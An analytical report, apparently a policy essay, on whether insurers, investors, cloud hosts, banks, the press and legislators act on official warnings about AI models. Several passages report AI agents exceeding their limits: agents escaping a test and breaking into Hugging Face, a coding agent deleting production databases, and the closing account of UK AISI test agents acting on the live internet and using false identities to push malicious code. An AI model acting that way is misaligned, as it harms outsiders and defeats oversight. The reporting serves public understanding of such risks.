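Apple and Google have enforced their rules unevenly. The senators contrasted the companies' response to Grok with how quickly they removed apps that let people lawfully report immigration enforcement, after pressure from the Department of Homeland Security. Office of Senator Ossoff's *Letter to Apple re Nudify Apps* (2026) cites a January investigation that found dozens of apps in the two stores for making fake nude images. A non-binding request seems to work better when the companies have reason to fear the officials making it, or when the app is already a public scandal.

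### What the Binance warning adds

British banks responded more quickly to a warning about the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. On 26 June 2021 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat their customers, warned consumers that Binance Markets Limited, a company in the Binance group, could not do regulated business in Britain without the FCA's consent. The FCA had also placed binding requirements on the company, but it did not order banks to stop payments to Binance, and people could still lawfully buy cryptocurrency on Binance's website.

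Barclays told customers on 5 July that it was stopping card payments to Binance, and Santander UK blocked payments a few days later. Both banks referred to the FCA's warning, and both still let customers withdraw money from Binance.

The FCA both issued the warning and supervised the banks, so a bank that ignored the warning might later have to explain to the FCA why it had let customers send money to Binance. Neither UK AISI nor its American counterpart supervises cloud hosts. The closest parallel in AI is a bank that uses a model its supervisor has questioned, but that supervisor has power over the bank, not the host.

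The banks also had their own costs to consider. Santander cited a rise in cryptocurrency fraud, and both banks had signed a voluntary code under which they repaid many victims of bank transfer scams. The code did not clearly cover customers who moved money into their own Binance accounts, but each fraud still brought complaints and staff costs. A cloud host bears few comparable costs when someone uses a model to attack a stranger's network. That might change if courts held hosts liable for such attacks, or if an attacker used the model against the host's own customers.

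The banks also had little to lose by blocking Binance. They did not own a large stake in it, and they could stop payments to one exchange without disrupting a customer's other business. But removing a model from a cloud catalogue could break software that customers rely on every day.

The warning's effect on Binance is less clear. In August 2021 Binance announced that all users would have to verify their identity. By then regulators in several other countries had also acted against it, so the banks' restrictions were at most one of several reasons.

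### When a host would act on a warning alone

| Case | Could the issuer penalise the intermediary? | The intermediary's own rules or liability | What the intermediary did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, 2026 | Yes, through its Pentagon contracts | Legal duties on defence work only | Kept selling Claude for other work |
| DeepSeek, 2025 | Not directly | Possible liability for illegal content | Refused to remove the app |
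| Grok, 2026 | The three senators could not on their own | Apple's content rules | Apple rejected updates until xAI changed the app |
| Binance, 2021 | Yes, the FCA supervised the banks | Costs of customer fraud | Some banks blocked payments |

The intermediaries went beyond what the law required in only two of these four cases, Grok and Binance. In both, they could connect the warning to a responsibility they already had, and they could act without losing much. Being answerable to the issuer of the warning probably helped in the Binance case, but Apple acted on Grok without being answerable to the issuer. The Claude case shows that even a powerful issuer may get only the legal minimum if the host earns a lot from the product. Four cases are too few to separate these causes with any confidence, particularly since Binance and Grok were also under pressure from elsewhere.

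A cloud host would therefore be most likely to act on a warning that a model endangers the host's own customers and breaks a rule the host already applies to every model in its catalogue. CAISI's finding that DeepSeek-based agents were easy to hijack comes fairly close to meeting both conditions. UK AISI's finding about Astra does not, because the danger is mostly to people who aren't the host's customers.

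Refusing a model before listing it also costs a host less than removing it later. Customers have not yet built anything on it, so the host loses only future fees, and the developer may still be able to delay the release or add safeguards. A testing body could make early refusal easier by sharing its findings with hosts during pre-deployment testing, if its agreement with the developer allowed that. It would also have to say whether those findings apply to the version the host would sell.

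Outsiders might never learn of such a refusal. MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026) reported Apple's January threat only in April, after the letter to the senators became public. A host that privately told a developer to fix a model before launch would have even less reason to disclose the demand, and the public would probably see only a later release date.

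## Insurers

Insurers pay for some of the harm that AI models cause, so they can lose money by ignoring a correct warning, which should make them unusually attentive. By late 2026, however, most of the AI exclusions American insurers had drafted did not distinguish between models, and the largest developers had so little insurance that losing it would barely affect them.

### Two kinds of cover

A warning about a model could affect the developer's liability cover or the policies of businesses that use the model. The two kinds of policy can cover the same event very differently. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) explains that a typical cyber policy covers unauthorised access whether the intruder is a person or a program. A victim's insurer might therefore pay to restore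 the victim's data and compensate it for lost business.

The company that runs the agent is less certain to be covered. Its cyber policy does not automatically pay if the agent attacks someone else. Errors and omissions cover, which pays for professional mistakes, generally requires a claimant to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, and an agent going rogue doesn't prove that by itself. Directors' and officers' cover may pay if shareholders claim that the directors misled them about the risk.

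### How a warning could enter a policy

To act on a warning, an underwriter, who decides whether to insure a company and at what price, has to know about the warning and know that the applicant uses the model. A Lloyd's Market Association survey found that insurers collect little data on this, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Some insurers are starting to ask, including Beazley, which now asks applicants structured questions about AI governance. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* describes policies that cover only a "declared and scheduled" model. An underwriter could refuse to add a model to such a policy after a bad test result.

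In England, a business applying for insurance must also disclose material facts that it knows or ought to know. It doesn't have to disclose what the insurer should already know, which could include a well-publicised warning. American insurers rely more on the questions they ask, and can often cancel a policy if the applicant answered an important one falsely.

Disclosure may matter most for findings that nobody publishes. A developer that gets bad results from pre-deployment testing might have to share them with its insurer. If it doesn't, the insurer might later refuse a claim. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports a similar point from David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI. Speaking about a voluntary industry agreement on safety controls, he suggested that an insurer could sometimes use an internally reported safety issue to deny directors' cover.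 Directors whose own money is at risk have a strong reason to fix a reported flaw, but they may also be tempted to discourage staff from reporting one.

At renewal the insurer can raise the price, cap what it pays for AI losses, exclude them or demand a safeguard. A 10% rise on a $200,000 premium would cost a customer $20,000, which is unlikely to make it give up a model that saves it $1m a year. A safeguard would probably do more good, but the customer can only change how it uses the model. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production databases of PocketOS, a software company, in nine seconds, using an access token with too many permissions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). An insurer could have insisted on narrower permissions, which would have helped PocketOS without requiring any change from the model's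 developer.

### The market in late 2026

Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office writes standard policy forms for much of the American market, introduced optional generative-AI exclusions in January 2026. The main form removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. Verisk's definition of generative AI, quoted in Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, includes any model trained on data that can create content such as text or code. The exclusion applies whether the model passed or failed a government test, so a customer gains no cover by switching to a safer one.

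Insurers have filed many AI exclusions but seem to have used few of them so far. Bloomberg Law cites 2,369 filings for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026, yet calls the rollout limited. W.R. Berkley proposed especially broad wording that bars claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, while AIG says it has no current plans to apply its exclusion. Carrier Management (2026) reported in July that nobody would know how widely insurers were using exclusions until renewals came in. In October Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told leading insurers that it would advise clients to seek coverage from other insurers if they imposed AI exclusions.

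Leading cyber insurers, by contrast, have added wording that confirms they cover security failures caused by AI, but the amount covered can be small. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of a $5m policy that pays only $500,000 on an AI claim.

Specialist insurers come closest to judging individual models. Munich Re agrees a target error rate with the customer and pays if the model misses it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) requires AI agents to meet its safety standard, and outside testers check every quarter that they do. Either insurer could probably add a government test to its terms without much difficulty. But both limit cover to $50m per customer, and a rival, Armilla, limits it to $25m.

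The agent incidents of summer 2026 had a limited effect on insurance policies. Verisk was already considering exclusions for AI agents on 10 July, before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and was still considering them in October. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* found in late August that insurers were mostly clarifying the wording of their policies. Some were discussing exclusions for events in which one model causes losses at many companies.

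No insurer appears to have publicly changed its terms because of a government finding about a particular model. For example, UK AISI reported on 4 August that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. CSIS discusses that finding but describes no insurer that acted on it. Insurers rarely publish the terms they offer individual companies, so some may have changed them privately.

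### Who pays for an excluded loss

OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and other developers offer similar terms. If a customer pays $200,000 a year for a model and an agent built on it causes a $5m loss, the developer would owe the customer at most $200,000.

| Customer's policy | Developer pays | Insurer pays | Customer pays |
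|---|---|---|---|
| Covers AI losses in full | $0.2m | $4.8m | $0 |
| Caps AI losses at $500,000 | $0.2m | $0.5m | $4.3m |
| Excludes AI losses | $0.2m | $0 | $4.8m |

An exclusion in a customer's insurance policy moves the loss from the insurer to the customer. The developer pays the same amount either way, so the exclusion gives it no direct reason to change its release. Intellectual property claims are the main exception, because OpenAI, Anthropic and some other suppliers promise to cover those for their customers.

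Exclusions could still hurt developers if businesses became afraid to use AI without insurance. CSIS, a Washington think tank, expects this to slow adoption across the economy. Its study had funding from Fathom, a nonprofit that developed one of the remedies the study recommends. But the avoidable share would be close to zero, because the exclusion would apply whichever model the customer used. The same is true of a warning about a whole class of models.

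Insurers would also be slow to respond to a warning, because most business policies run for a year and an insurer usually can't change one halfway through. If renewals fall evenly across the year, only about a twelfth of policies come up for renewal in the month after a warning, and the average wait is six months. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely in July 2026, and by 1 December UK AISI was publishing tests of GPT-6.2 Astra. By the time many insurers could change their terms, customers would already have replaced the model.

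Insurers can withdraw cover faster when their contracts allow it. During the war with Iran, they withdrew war-risk cover for ships in the Strait of Hormuz on 5 March 2026, within days of the first fighting. An AI policy could similarly let insurers suspend cover for a named model after an official warning, but customers would probably resist a policy under which they could lose cover when they most needed it.

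### Why developers have little cover to lose

Anthropic says in its prospectus that any single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry as a whole, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the exposure from a catastrophic AI incident. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* also quotes the prospectus's description of the market for AI-specific cover as "nascent and evolving".

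The insurance cover reported so far is small. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300m of cover for emerging AI risks. Anthropic takes in that much in less than three days at its second-quarter pace. Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5bn copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

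Suppose a developer pays $20m a year for $300m of cover and has a 5% chance each year of a claim that uses all of it. The expected payout is $15m a year. If the insurer withdraws after a warning, the developer takes on that expected loss but saves the $20m premium. It also loses some protection against a bad year, which matters less to a company with tens of billions in the bank. Losing the cover is therefore a weak reason to delay a release if the delay would mean giving up $500m.

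The developer may value insurance more as a signal to others than for the payout. Hindustan Times reports that the specialist policies insurers sell to the major AI companies serve partly to reassure regulators and investors, because they show that an outsider has assessed the risk. Losing a policy after a government warning would suggest that the insurer had changed its assessment. Some business customers also refuse to deal with suppliers that can't prove they are insured.

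Developers can partly avoid this pressure by insuring themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up captives, which are insurance companies owned by the business they insure. A captive has little freedom to refuse to cover its owner.

### The dispute over regulation by insurance

Law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in 2012 that insurers can act as private regulators. An insurer that will pay for accidents has a reason to study them, inspect its customers, charge careless ones more and refuse to cover the worst. American car insurers, for example, jointly fund an institute whose crash ratings have influenced car design. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 with cases in which insurers underpriced risks to win market share, failed to cooperate on safety, or helped customers avoid liability through superficial compliance.

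Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, examines when insurance reduces harm and when it doesn't. Insurance can make a company less careful because somebody else will pay, a problem known as moral hazard. Insurers reduce harm overall only if their prevention efforts outweigh moral hazard and companies were taking too little care to begin with. Trout thinks insurers can help most with accidents that are rare, very large and harm people other than customers, since customers already put some pressure on companies to make products safe for themselves. Customers also respond least to official warnings about this kind of harm, so insurers would fill a gap that warnings leave.

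A developer can lose only what it owns, so it also doesn't bear the full risk of very large losses. If a developer with assets of $100bn has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $1bn a year, but the developer's own expected loss is only $100m. An insurer that covered the full amount would charge at least $1bn a year, which would make the developer face the whole risk. But no insurer could cover $1 trillion, and the developer would have no reason to buy the policy voluntarily.

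Correlated losses make such cover harder to sell. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance a year of a $10m loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about $100m a year on average, and usually between $40m and $160m. If all the losses come from one flaw in a model that every customer uses, the average is still $100m, but each year the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $10bn. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said the industry could absorb a single $400m loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 linked claims from one AI provider's error, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*.

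Abraham and Schwarcz's doubts seem more convincing for the current market. An insurer that undercharges for covering a rare disaster can look profitable for years. Cyber insurance isn't encouraging either. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded in 2025 that cyber insurers had competed on price and breadth of cover while making shallow security demands.

Trout's earlier *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) argues that the largest risks could be an exception, because insurers would have to pool their money to cover them. They would then stop undercutting one another and could share the cost of safety research. Nuclear insurers work this way and send specialised engineers to inspect plants. The argument seems plausible, but no such pool exists yet for AI, and Trout works for AIUC, which would benefit from a larger market.

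Official tests could supply some of the information insurers lack. The broker Gallagher Re concluded in June that restricted releases and outdated benchmarks had left insurers unable to evaluate frontier models. A UK AISI report would help by showing what a model can do, but underwriters also need to know how often such models cause losses and how large those losses are. Insurers' interest in the tests also depends on liability law. If the courts don't hold OpenAI responsible when a criminal uses Astra to break into a network, OpenAI's liability insurer has no damages to pay and little reason to consider that risk.

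### What compulsory cover would alter

Most major oil ports require tankers to carry liability insurance. When the United States and its European allies cut off that insurance for ships carrying Iranian oil in 2012, Iran's exports fell sharply. If the law similarly required developers to have insurance before releasing a frontier model, an insurer's refusal would block the release.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory liability insurance modelled on the nuclear power industry's. Trout favours a narrow version that would require a few major developers to insure against catastrophes. They would preferably do so through a specialised mutual insurer that they owned together, and could not use a captive insurer owned by a single developer.

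Higher premiums alone would probably not delay a release. If a warning raised the estimated chance of a $20bn insured loss from 0.5% to 1% a year, the expected loss would rise by $100m a year, or about $8m a month. A developer that gains $500m by releasing a month earlier would pay the extra premium. It would have to wait only if the insurer refused cover until the developer fixed the flaw.

Developers might also take warnings about one another's models seriously if they shared the cost of accidents. Under the American nuclear scheme, each operator buys private insurance, and the whole industry contributes if an accident costs more than that insurance covers. A July 2026 report by AIUC, several insurers and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI outlined an AI version, with about $500m of private insurance and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. If five developers shared a $20bn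 pool equally, each could owe $4bn for a rival's accident. That would give them good reason to want the insurer to inspect the rival closely, although a mutual insurer owned by all five might be lenient with all of them.

A pool of that size would not cover the worst disasters. It would be smaller than the $81bn Anthropic raised from its share sale, so it would do little to make a developer face losses beyond its own wealth. Its main benefit would be an inspector who could say no. CSIS points out that nuclear accidents are easier to insure because they happen at known sites under a single regulator, whereas one faulty model could cause losses in thousands of businesses. AI losses are therefore harder to count, but inspections before release should be more manageable because there are only a handful of frontier developers.

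## Investors

Anthropic can manage with little insurance because investors have given it so much money. By the end of June 2026 it had raised $141.1bn and held almost $132bn in cash and short-term investments, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. In November it raised over $100bn more. Investors who believed an official warning could in principle withhold such funding. Few seem to have done so in 2026, and research on other industries suggests that investors mostly react to harm to a company's own customers or shareholders.

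### How a warning could reach the developer's finances

A warning can lower the developer's share price. If the developer is about to sell new shares, it will then raise less cash. Anthropic sold about 956 million new shares at $83 in its flotation, so each 1% off the price would have cost it about $794m, more than the $500m that the developer in the earlier hypothetical example gained by releasing a month early. After the sale, a fall in the price mostly hurts shareholders. It hurts the company later if the company sells more shares or has to give staff more of them to make up the same pay.

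A warning just before a flotation could therefore matter a lot. If it had a 25% chance of cutting Anthropic's price by 5%, the expected loss would have been almost $1bn. But a developer could respond by postponing the share sale instead of the model's release. According to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, OpenAI postponed its flotation, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this was to address safety concerns.

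Lenders can also charge more or refuse to lend. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade. If a warning raised the interest rate on $50bn of borrowing by one percentage point, the developer would pay an extra $500m a year, or about $42m a month. That alone would not delay many releases, but Anthropic has committed to spending nearly $900bn on computing and will probably need to raise more money. Its suppliers also borrow. The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* quotes the company's caution that if they lose access to financing, capacity "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". A warning that made lenders nervous about AI in general could therefore reduce a developer's computing power even if its own loans were unaffected.

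Finally, investors who lose money can sue if the developer concealed or misdescribed a risk it knew about.

An investor's influence depends on how it holds its stake. Private funders, like those who put $65bn into Anthropic in May 2026 at a $965bn valuation, deal with the company directly. They can ask to see unpublished test results and refuse to invest without them. Public shareholders have to rely on filings and the news, and their easiest response is to sell.

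Anthropic's public shareholders cannot outvote its founders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven co-founders control a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and a separate trust generally elects a majority of the directors. Management could therefore ignore a falling share price, whether it wanted to delay a model or release one. But each founder expected to keep shares worth more than $18bn, so a 10% fall would cost each of them about $1.8bn on paper.

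Cloud and chip companies invest in Anthropic and also sell to it. Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD joined a $26bn private placement alongside the flotation, and Nvidia was to provide $10bn of it. Some of that money will presumably come back to them as payment for chips and computing power. An investor that is also a supplier has less reason than a pension fund to withdraw after a warning, because withdrawing would also hurt a customer.

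### Anthropic's flotation

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. Risk factors fill 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, the Associated Press reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* (Boston 25 News). Companies selling shares normally list many risks, but some of Anthropic's were unusual. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes the statement that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

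Anthropic also said its dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Other risks it described resemble the possible effects of an official warning. Anthropic said it might discover a model's abilities only after deployment and have to withdraw or retrain the model "at significant expense", as The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports. It added that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring "sweeping regulatory responses".

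On 18 November, the day before trading began, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accused Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself (recursive self-improvement) while quietly weakening its safety pledges, and concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signatories included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow and the legal scholar Laurence Tribe. At least 80 prominent people had signed at launch, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, counted about 430 by the following evening. The total later passed 1,000.

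Anthropic set its price that same day at $83 a share, above its advertised range of $70–78. The base offering raised $81.3bn, beating SpaceX's record of $75bn, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). At $83 a share, the company was worth roughly $1.5 trillion, including shares promised to staff. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the banks running the sale had used their option to buy more shares, which took the total to 1.127 billion. This brought the amount raised to about $93.5bn.

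The flotation is weak evidence that investors don't care about safety warnings. The statement came from private critics and contained no new test results, and investors had already had three weeks to read about most of the same dangers in the prospectus.

The statement also came very late. Bloomberg had reported on 15 November that investors wanted nearly seven times as many shares as were on offer (Mascarenhas and Lipschultz, *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*). Even if the statement had halved that demand, investors would still have wanted more than three times the shares available. An official warning on the same day would have had the same problem, although a serious new finding might have forced Anthropic to amend its prospectus before selling any shares.

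Some investors may even have been attracted by what critics objected to. The physicist Max Tegmark, one of the signatories, complained that Anthropic was boasting to prospective investors that recursive self-improvement was its "competitive advantage". A government report that a model is alarmingly capable could also attract investors, as UK AISI's findings about Mythos may have attracted banks.

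### The first two weeks of trading

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Other news |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November | $83 (offer) | Critics publish their statement |
| 19 November | $97.17 (close) | US share indexes fall |
| About 24 November | About $78 | AI shares fall generally |
| 30 November | $106.45 | Anthropic delays training; UK AISI's letter appears |
| 3 December | $119.68 (close) | Shares react to news about cryptography |

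The first-day figures are from The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026), and the price of about $78 is from finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Now Trading as ANT* (2026). The shares fell below $83 around the time of the Axios report on unreleased models, but finanzen.at's *Prediction* (2026) attributes the fall to general pressure on AI shares, including worries about spending.

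The rise on 30 November is just as hard to interpret. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*, an automated market report, describes the training delay as bad news but also lists an analyst's higher revenue estimate and the company's addition to MSCI indexes, which requires some funds to buy the shares. Investors may have welcomed the delay, or disliked it and bought for other reasons.

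### Harm to customers and harm to outsiders

John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo studied how investors respond to official findings of misconduct in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017). They looked at a few dozen listed firms that the UK's Financial Services Authority or the London Stock Exchange penalised between 2001 and 2011. Both bodies normally kept an investigation private until it ended, so investors usually learned of the accusation and the penalty at the same time.

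For each firm, the researchers estimated how its shares would have moved that day given the rest of the market. They treated the difference between the estimated and actual movement as the effect of the announcement. They then subtracted the fine and any compensation the firm had to pay. The remainder was the reputational loss, meaning the future business that investors expected the firm to lose.

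On average, this reputational loss was nearly nine times the size of the fine, and firms lost that market value on top of the fine itself. The loss was negligible unless the firm had harmed people it dealt with, such as customers or investors, rather than outsiders.

A customer who learns that a bank has cheated its customers will demand better terms or go elsewhere, which lowers the bank's profits, but people who never dealt with the bank have no business to withdraw. By the same reasoning, investors should expect a warning like CAISI's about DeepSeek to reduce a developer's sales more than one like UK AISI's about Astra.

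Investors could react more or less strongly to an AI warning than they did in these cases. The British regulators had established that a firm broke the rules, whereas a warning about a model usually concerns something that may happen, and the developer may have done nothing unlawful. But the harm from a frontier model could be far larger than anything in the study. If it were large enough to bring lawsuits or new laws, the developer would have to pay for harm to outsiders, and investors would have reason to anticipate that. The study's sample is also small and covers only one country's financial markets.

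A developer can pay for harm only up to what it has, so investors will give less weight to harm beyond that point. In the opinion article *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the prospectus treats every harm as a possible cost to Anthropic and leaves out the harm its products might do to everyone else. A prospectus is meant to cover risks to the company, and those are also roughly the risks that a share price can reflect.

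In the extreme case of human extinction, share prices could barely reflect the risk even if every investor believed in it. Suppose a share will be worth $100 if all goes well, and there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone. The expected payout is $90, but the share could still trade close to $100. Selling it to hold cash or government bonds would give an investor no protection, because those would also be worthless if everyone died.

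Large catastrophes that leave people alive are different, because a diversified investor would also own the companies that suffer. A pension fund might lose more on its bank shares after a major AI-assisted cyberattack than it had made on the developer. Such funds therefore have a financial reason to want safer releases. But each holds only a small part of the developer, and would pay the full cost of any campaign for safer releases while sharing the benefit with every other investor.

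Trading on 3 December fits this pattern, though one day can't establish it. An internal Claude research model had found new mathematical results bearing on some cryptography, and American agencies said recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to the systems in use. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares closed up 7.1%. By early afternoon the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase was down 8.5%, while the security company Palo Alto Networks was up 16.9%. If the discoveries caused these movements, investors valued Anthropic more highly even as they lowered their valuations of companies its technology might harm.

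### Peloton's warning and recall

A company's shares can fall when a government warning concerns its own customers. On Saturday 17 April 2021 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) told people with small children or pets to stop using Peloton's Tread+ treadmill. It knew of 39 incidents, including the death of a child. Peloton called the warning inaccurate and misleading and kept selling the machine. Its shares fell about 7% on Monday 19 April.

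On 5 May Peloton and the CPSC announced a recall of about 125,000 machines, and Peloton's chief executive apologised for not cooperating sooner. The shares fell nearly 15% that day, about twice as much as after the warning. But investors had probably priced in some chance of a recall when the warning came out, in which case part of the first fall was due to the expected recall. Shares in other fast-growing companies were also weak that spring, so neither figure measures the CPSC's effect alone.

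Peloton publicly rejected a warning from the CPSC, then changed its decision within three weeks. By then its shares were falling, parents were worried, and the CPSC could sue to force a recall. UK AISI has no such power over OpenAI, and Astra does not pose a comparable danger to its buyers' children. An AI developer should therefore expect a smaller reaction to a UK AISI warning than Peloton faced.

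### Why share prices reveal so little about AI warnings

No study appears to have measured how a developer's share price responded to findings by UK AISI, CAISI or the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Such a study would be hard to do because OpenAI and DeepSeek have no listed shares, and Anthropic had none until 19 November. UK AISI's report of 1 December concerned OpenAI's models, so Anthropic's trading that week does not show how investors treat a warning about a company they own shares in.

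Listed developers such as Google and Microsoft earn money from so many products that other news would hide the effect of one warning on their share prices. The effect would also be hard to see in Anthropic's share price because the company is so large. A $500m loss is about 0.03% of its $1.5 trillion value, or less than three cents on an $83 share, and the price moves by far more on an ordinary day. A warning would have to convince investors that the company had lost around $30bn to move the price by even 2%. The share price could therefore stay flat even if a warning caused a loss big enough to delay a release.

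The June directive produced no share price reaction to measure either, because Anthropic was still a private company. It had sent regulators a draft of its prospectus on 1 June, eleven days before the order. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, reported the worry that its valuation did not account for the risk of a government switching off its main product overnight. Yet the valuation rose from $965bn in May to about $1.5 trillion in November. Revenue grew quickly over the same months and the government lifted the directive after 18 days, so the rise is weak evidence of what the order cost, but it suggests that investors saw the order as a temporary problem.

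### Disclosure duties

Legal risk may matter more than share prices, particularly when the public hasn't seen the official finding. A listed company has to describe its risks honestly, so a finding could put it in legal danger even if no investor sells shares.

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought shares in an offering sue if the registration statement was misleading about an important fact. They don't have to show intent to deceive, but they can recover only losses below the offering price. Anthropic's shares closed at $119.68 on 3 December, and would have to fall more than 30% from there before someone who bought at $83 and kept them could claim anything. A buyer who sold at $78 might claim $5 a share, unless Anthropic proved that the general fall in AI shares had caused the loss.

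For later statements, investors mostly rely on Rule 10b-5, which prohibits securities fraud. They have to show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly, and that they lost money because of it. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that leaving out a fact breaks this rule only if the omission makes something the company did say misleading.

A company can mislead investors by describing a known problem as a possibility. In 2018 Google found that a flaw in its social network had exposed users' data, but its parent, Alphabet, told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. A federal appeals court allowed the resulting lawsuit to proceed in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350m. A developer would be in a similar position if it told investors that a model "could" escape its controls after government testers had privately shown that the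 model did.

Once a body like UK AISI has published a result, later investors can read it and would struggle to argue that the developer hid it. The duty therefore matters most for unpublished findings from pre-deployment testing, which makes it a partial substitute for the public warnings CAISI no longer issues.

However, the developer can avoid this liability by disclosing the finding, without delaying or fixing the model. A paragraph in a quarterly report costs almost nothing compared with a month's lost sales. Even if the developer stays silent and loses in court, it may not have to pay for years, and the amount may be quite small. Anthropic's revenue was $16.96bn in the third quarter of 2026, so it took in the equivalent of Alphabet's settlement in about two days. Private lawsuits also require investors to have lost money, which depends on the share price. The Securities and Exchange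 Commission can act without proving such losses, but it too would be punishing the developer for how it described the risk, not for releasing the model.

Directors' duties bear more directly on the release decision. Boeing shareholders sued the company's directors for ignoring safety problems with the 737 MAX, and a Delaware court let the case go ahead in 2021. The directors settled for $237.5m, which their insurers paid. A government warning about a model would be good evidence that a board knew of a danger, so directors would want a record showing that they took it seriously.

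Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors must also balance shareholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct materially affects, which would include the victims of a cyberattack. Outsiders can't enforce this duty. Under Delaware law, a shareholder in a listed company can do so with a stake of $2m, so a fund worried about catastrophic risk could afford to sue. But directors generally satisfy the duty if they make an informed decision without a conflict of interest. A board that read UK AISI's report, discussed it carefully and released the model anyway would probably win.

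## The press and legislators

Legislators could change the law so that a board could no longer justify a release just by discussing the warning carefully. Like customers, insurers and investors, they mostly learn about warnings from the news. In 2026 reporters usually covered UK AISI's findings within a day, while legislators took much longer to act. Headlines did not always include the conditions of a test.

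### The August incident

On 4 August 2026 UK AISI disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations during one of its own tests. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs, across seven models, in which an agent was given a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of them the agent went beyond the simulation, and UK AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to win approval for it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

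Seventeen of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. About 21% of the Mythos 5 runs went out of bounds (9 of 43), compared with about 3% of the Sol runs (1 of 35). Neither rate is reliable, because some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so the runs were not independent.

The test conditions also made this behaviour more likely. UK AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and given the agents internet access without telling them how they could use it. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe wrongly that it could solve the challenge only by going out of scope. But agents misbehaved even in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. UK AISI could not say whether or when an agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

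Several outlets included at least one of these conditions near the top of their articles. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, written for technical readers, said in its subheading that the model had no safety filters. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* noted that neither model was on sale in the form UK AISI had tested. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) appeared the same day. Its opening sentence called UK AISI one of two "independent testing firms", so a hurried reader could miss that the finding came from a government.

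Business readers may have got a more alarming version from the law firm Pinsent Masons, whose one-minute summary was headlined *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*. "Unprompted" is accurate in the narrow sense that nobody told the agents to deceive anyone, but UK AISI had told them to attack a simulated network and had left them with internet access.

Commentators disagreed about who was at fault. Scientific American ran the headline *AI agents went rogue again*, while Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, blamed the institute, which he said had "accidentally attacked other companies". OpenAI noted in its account that the prompt had listed which networks were in scope but had not explained how the agents could use the internet.

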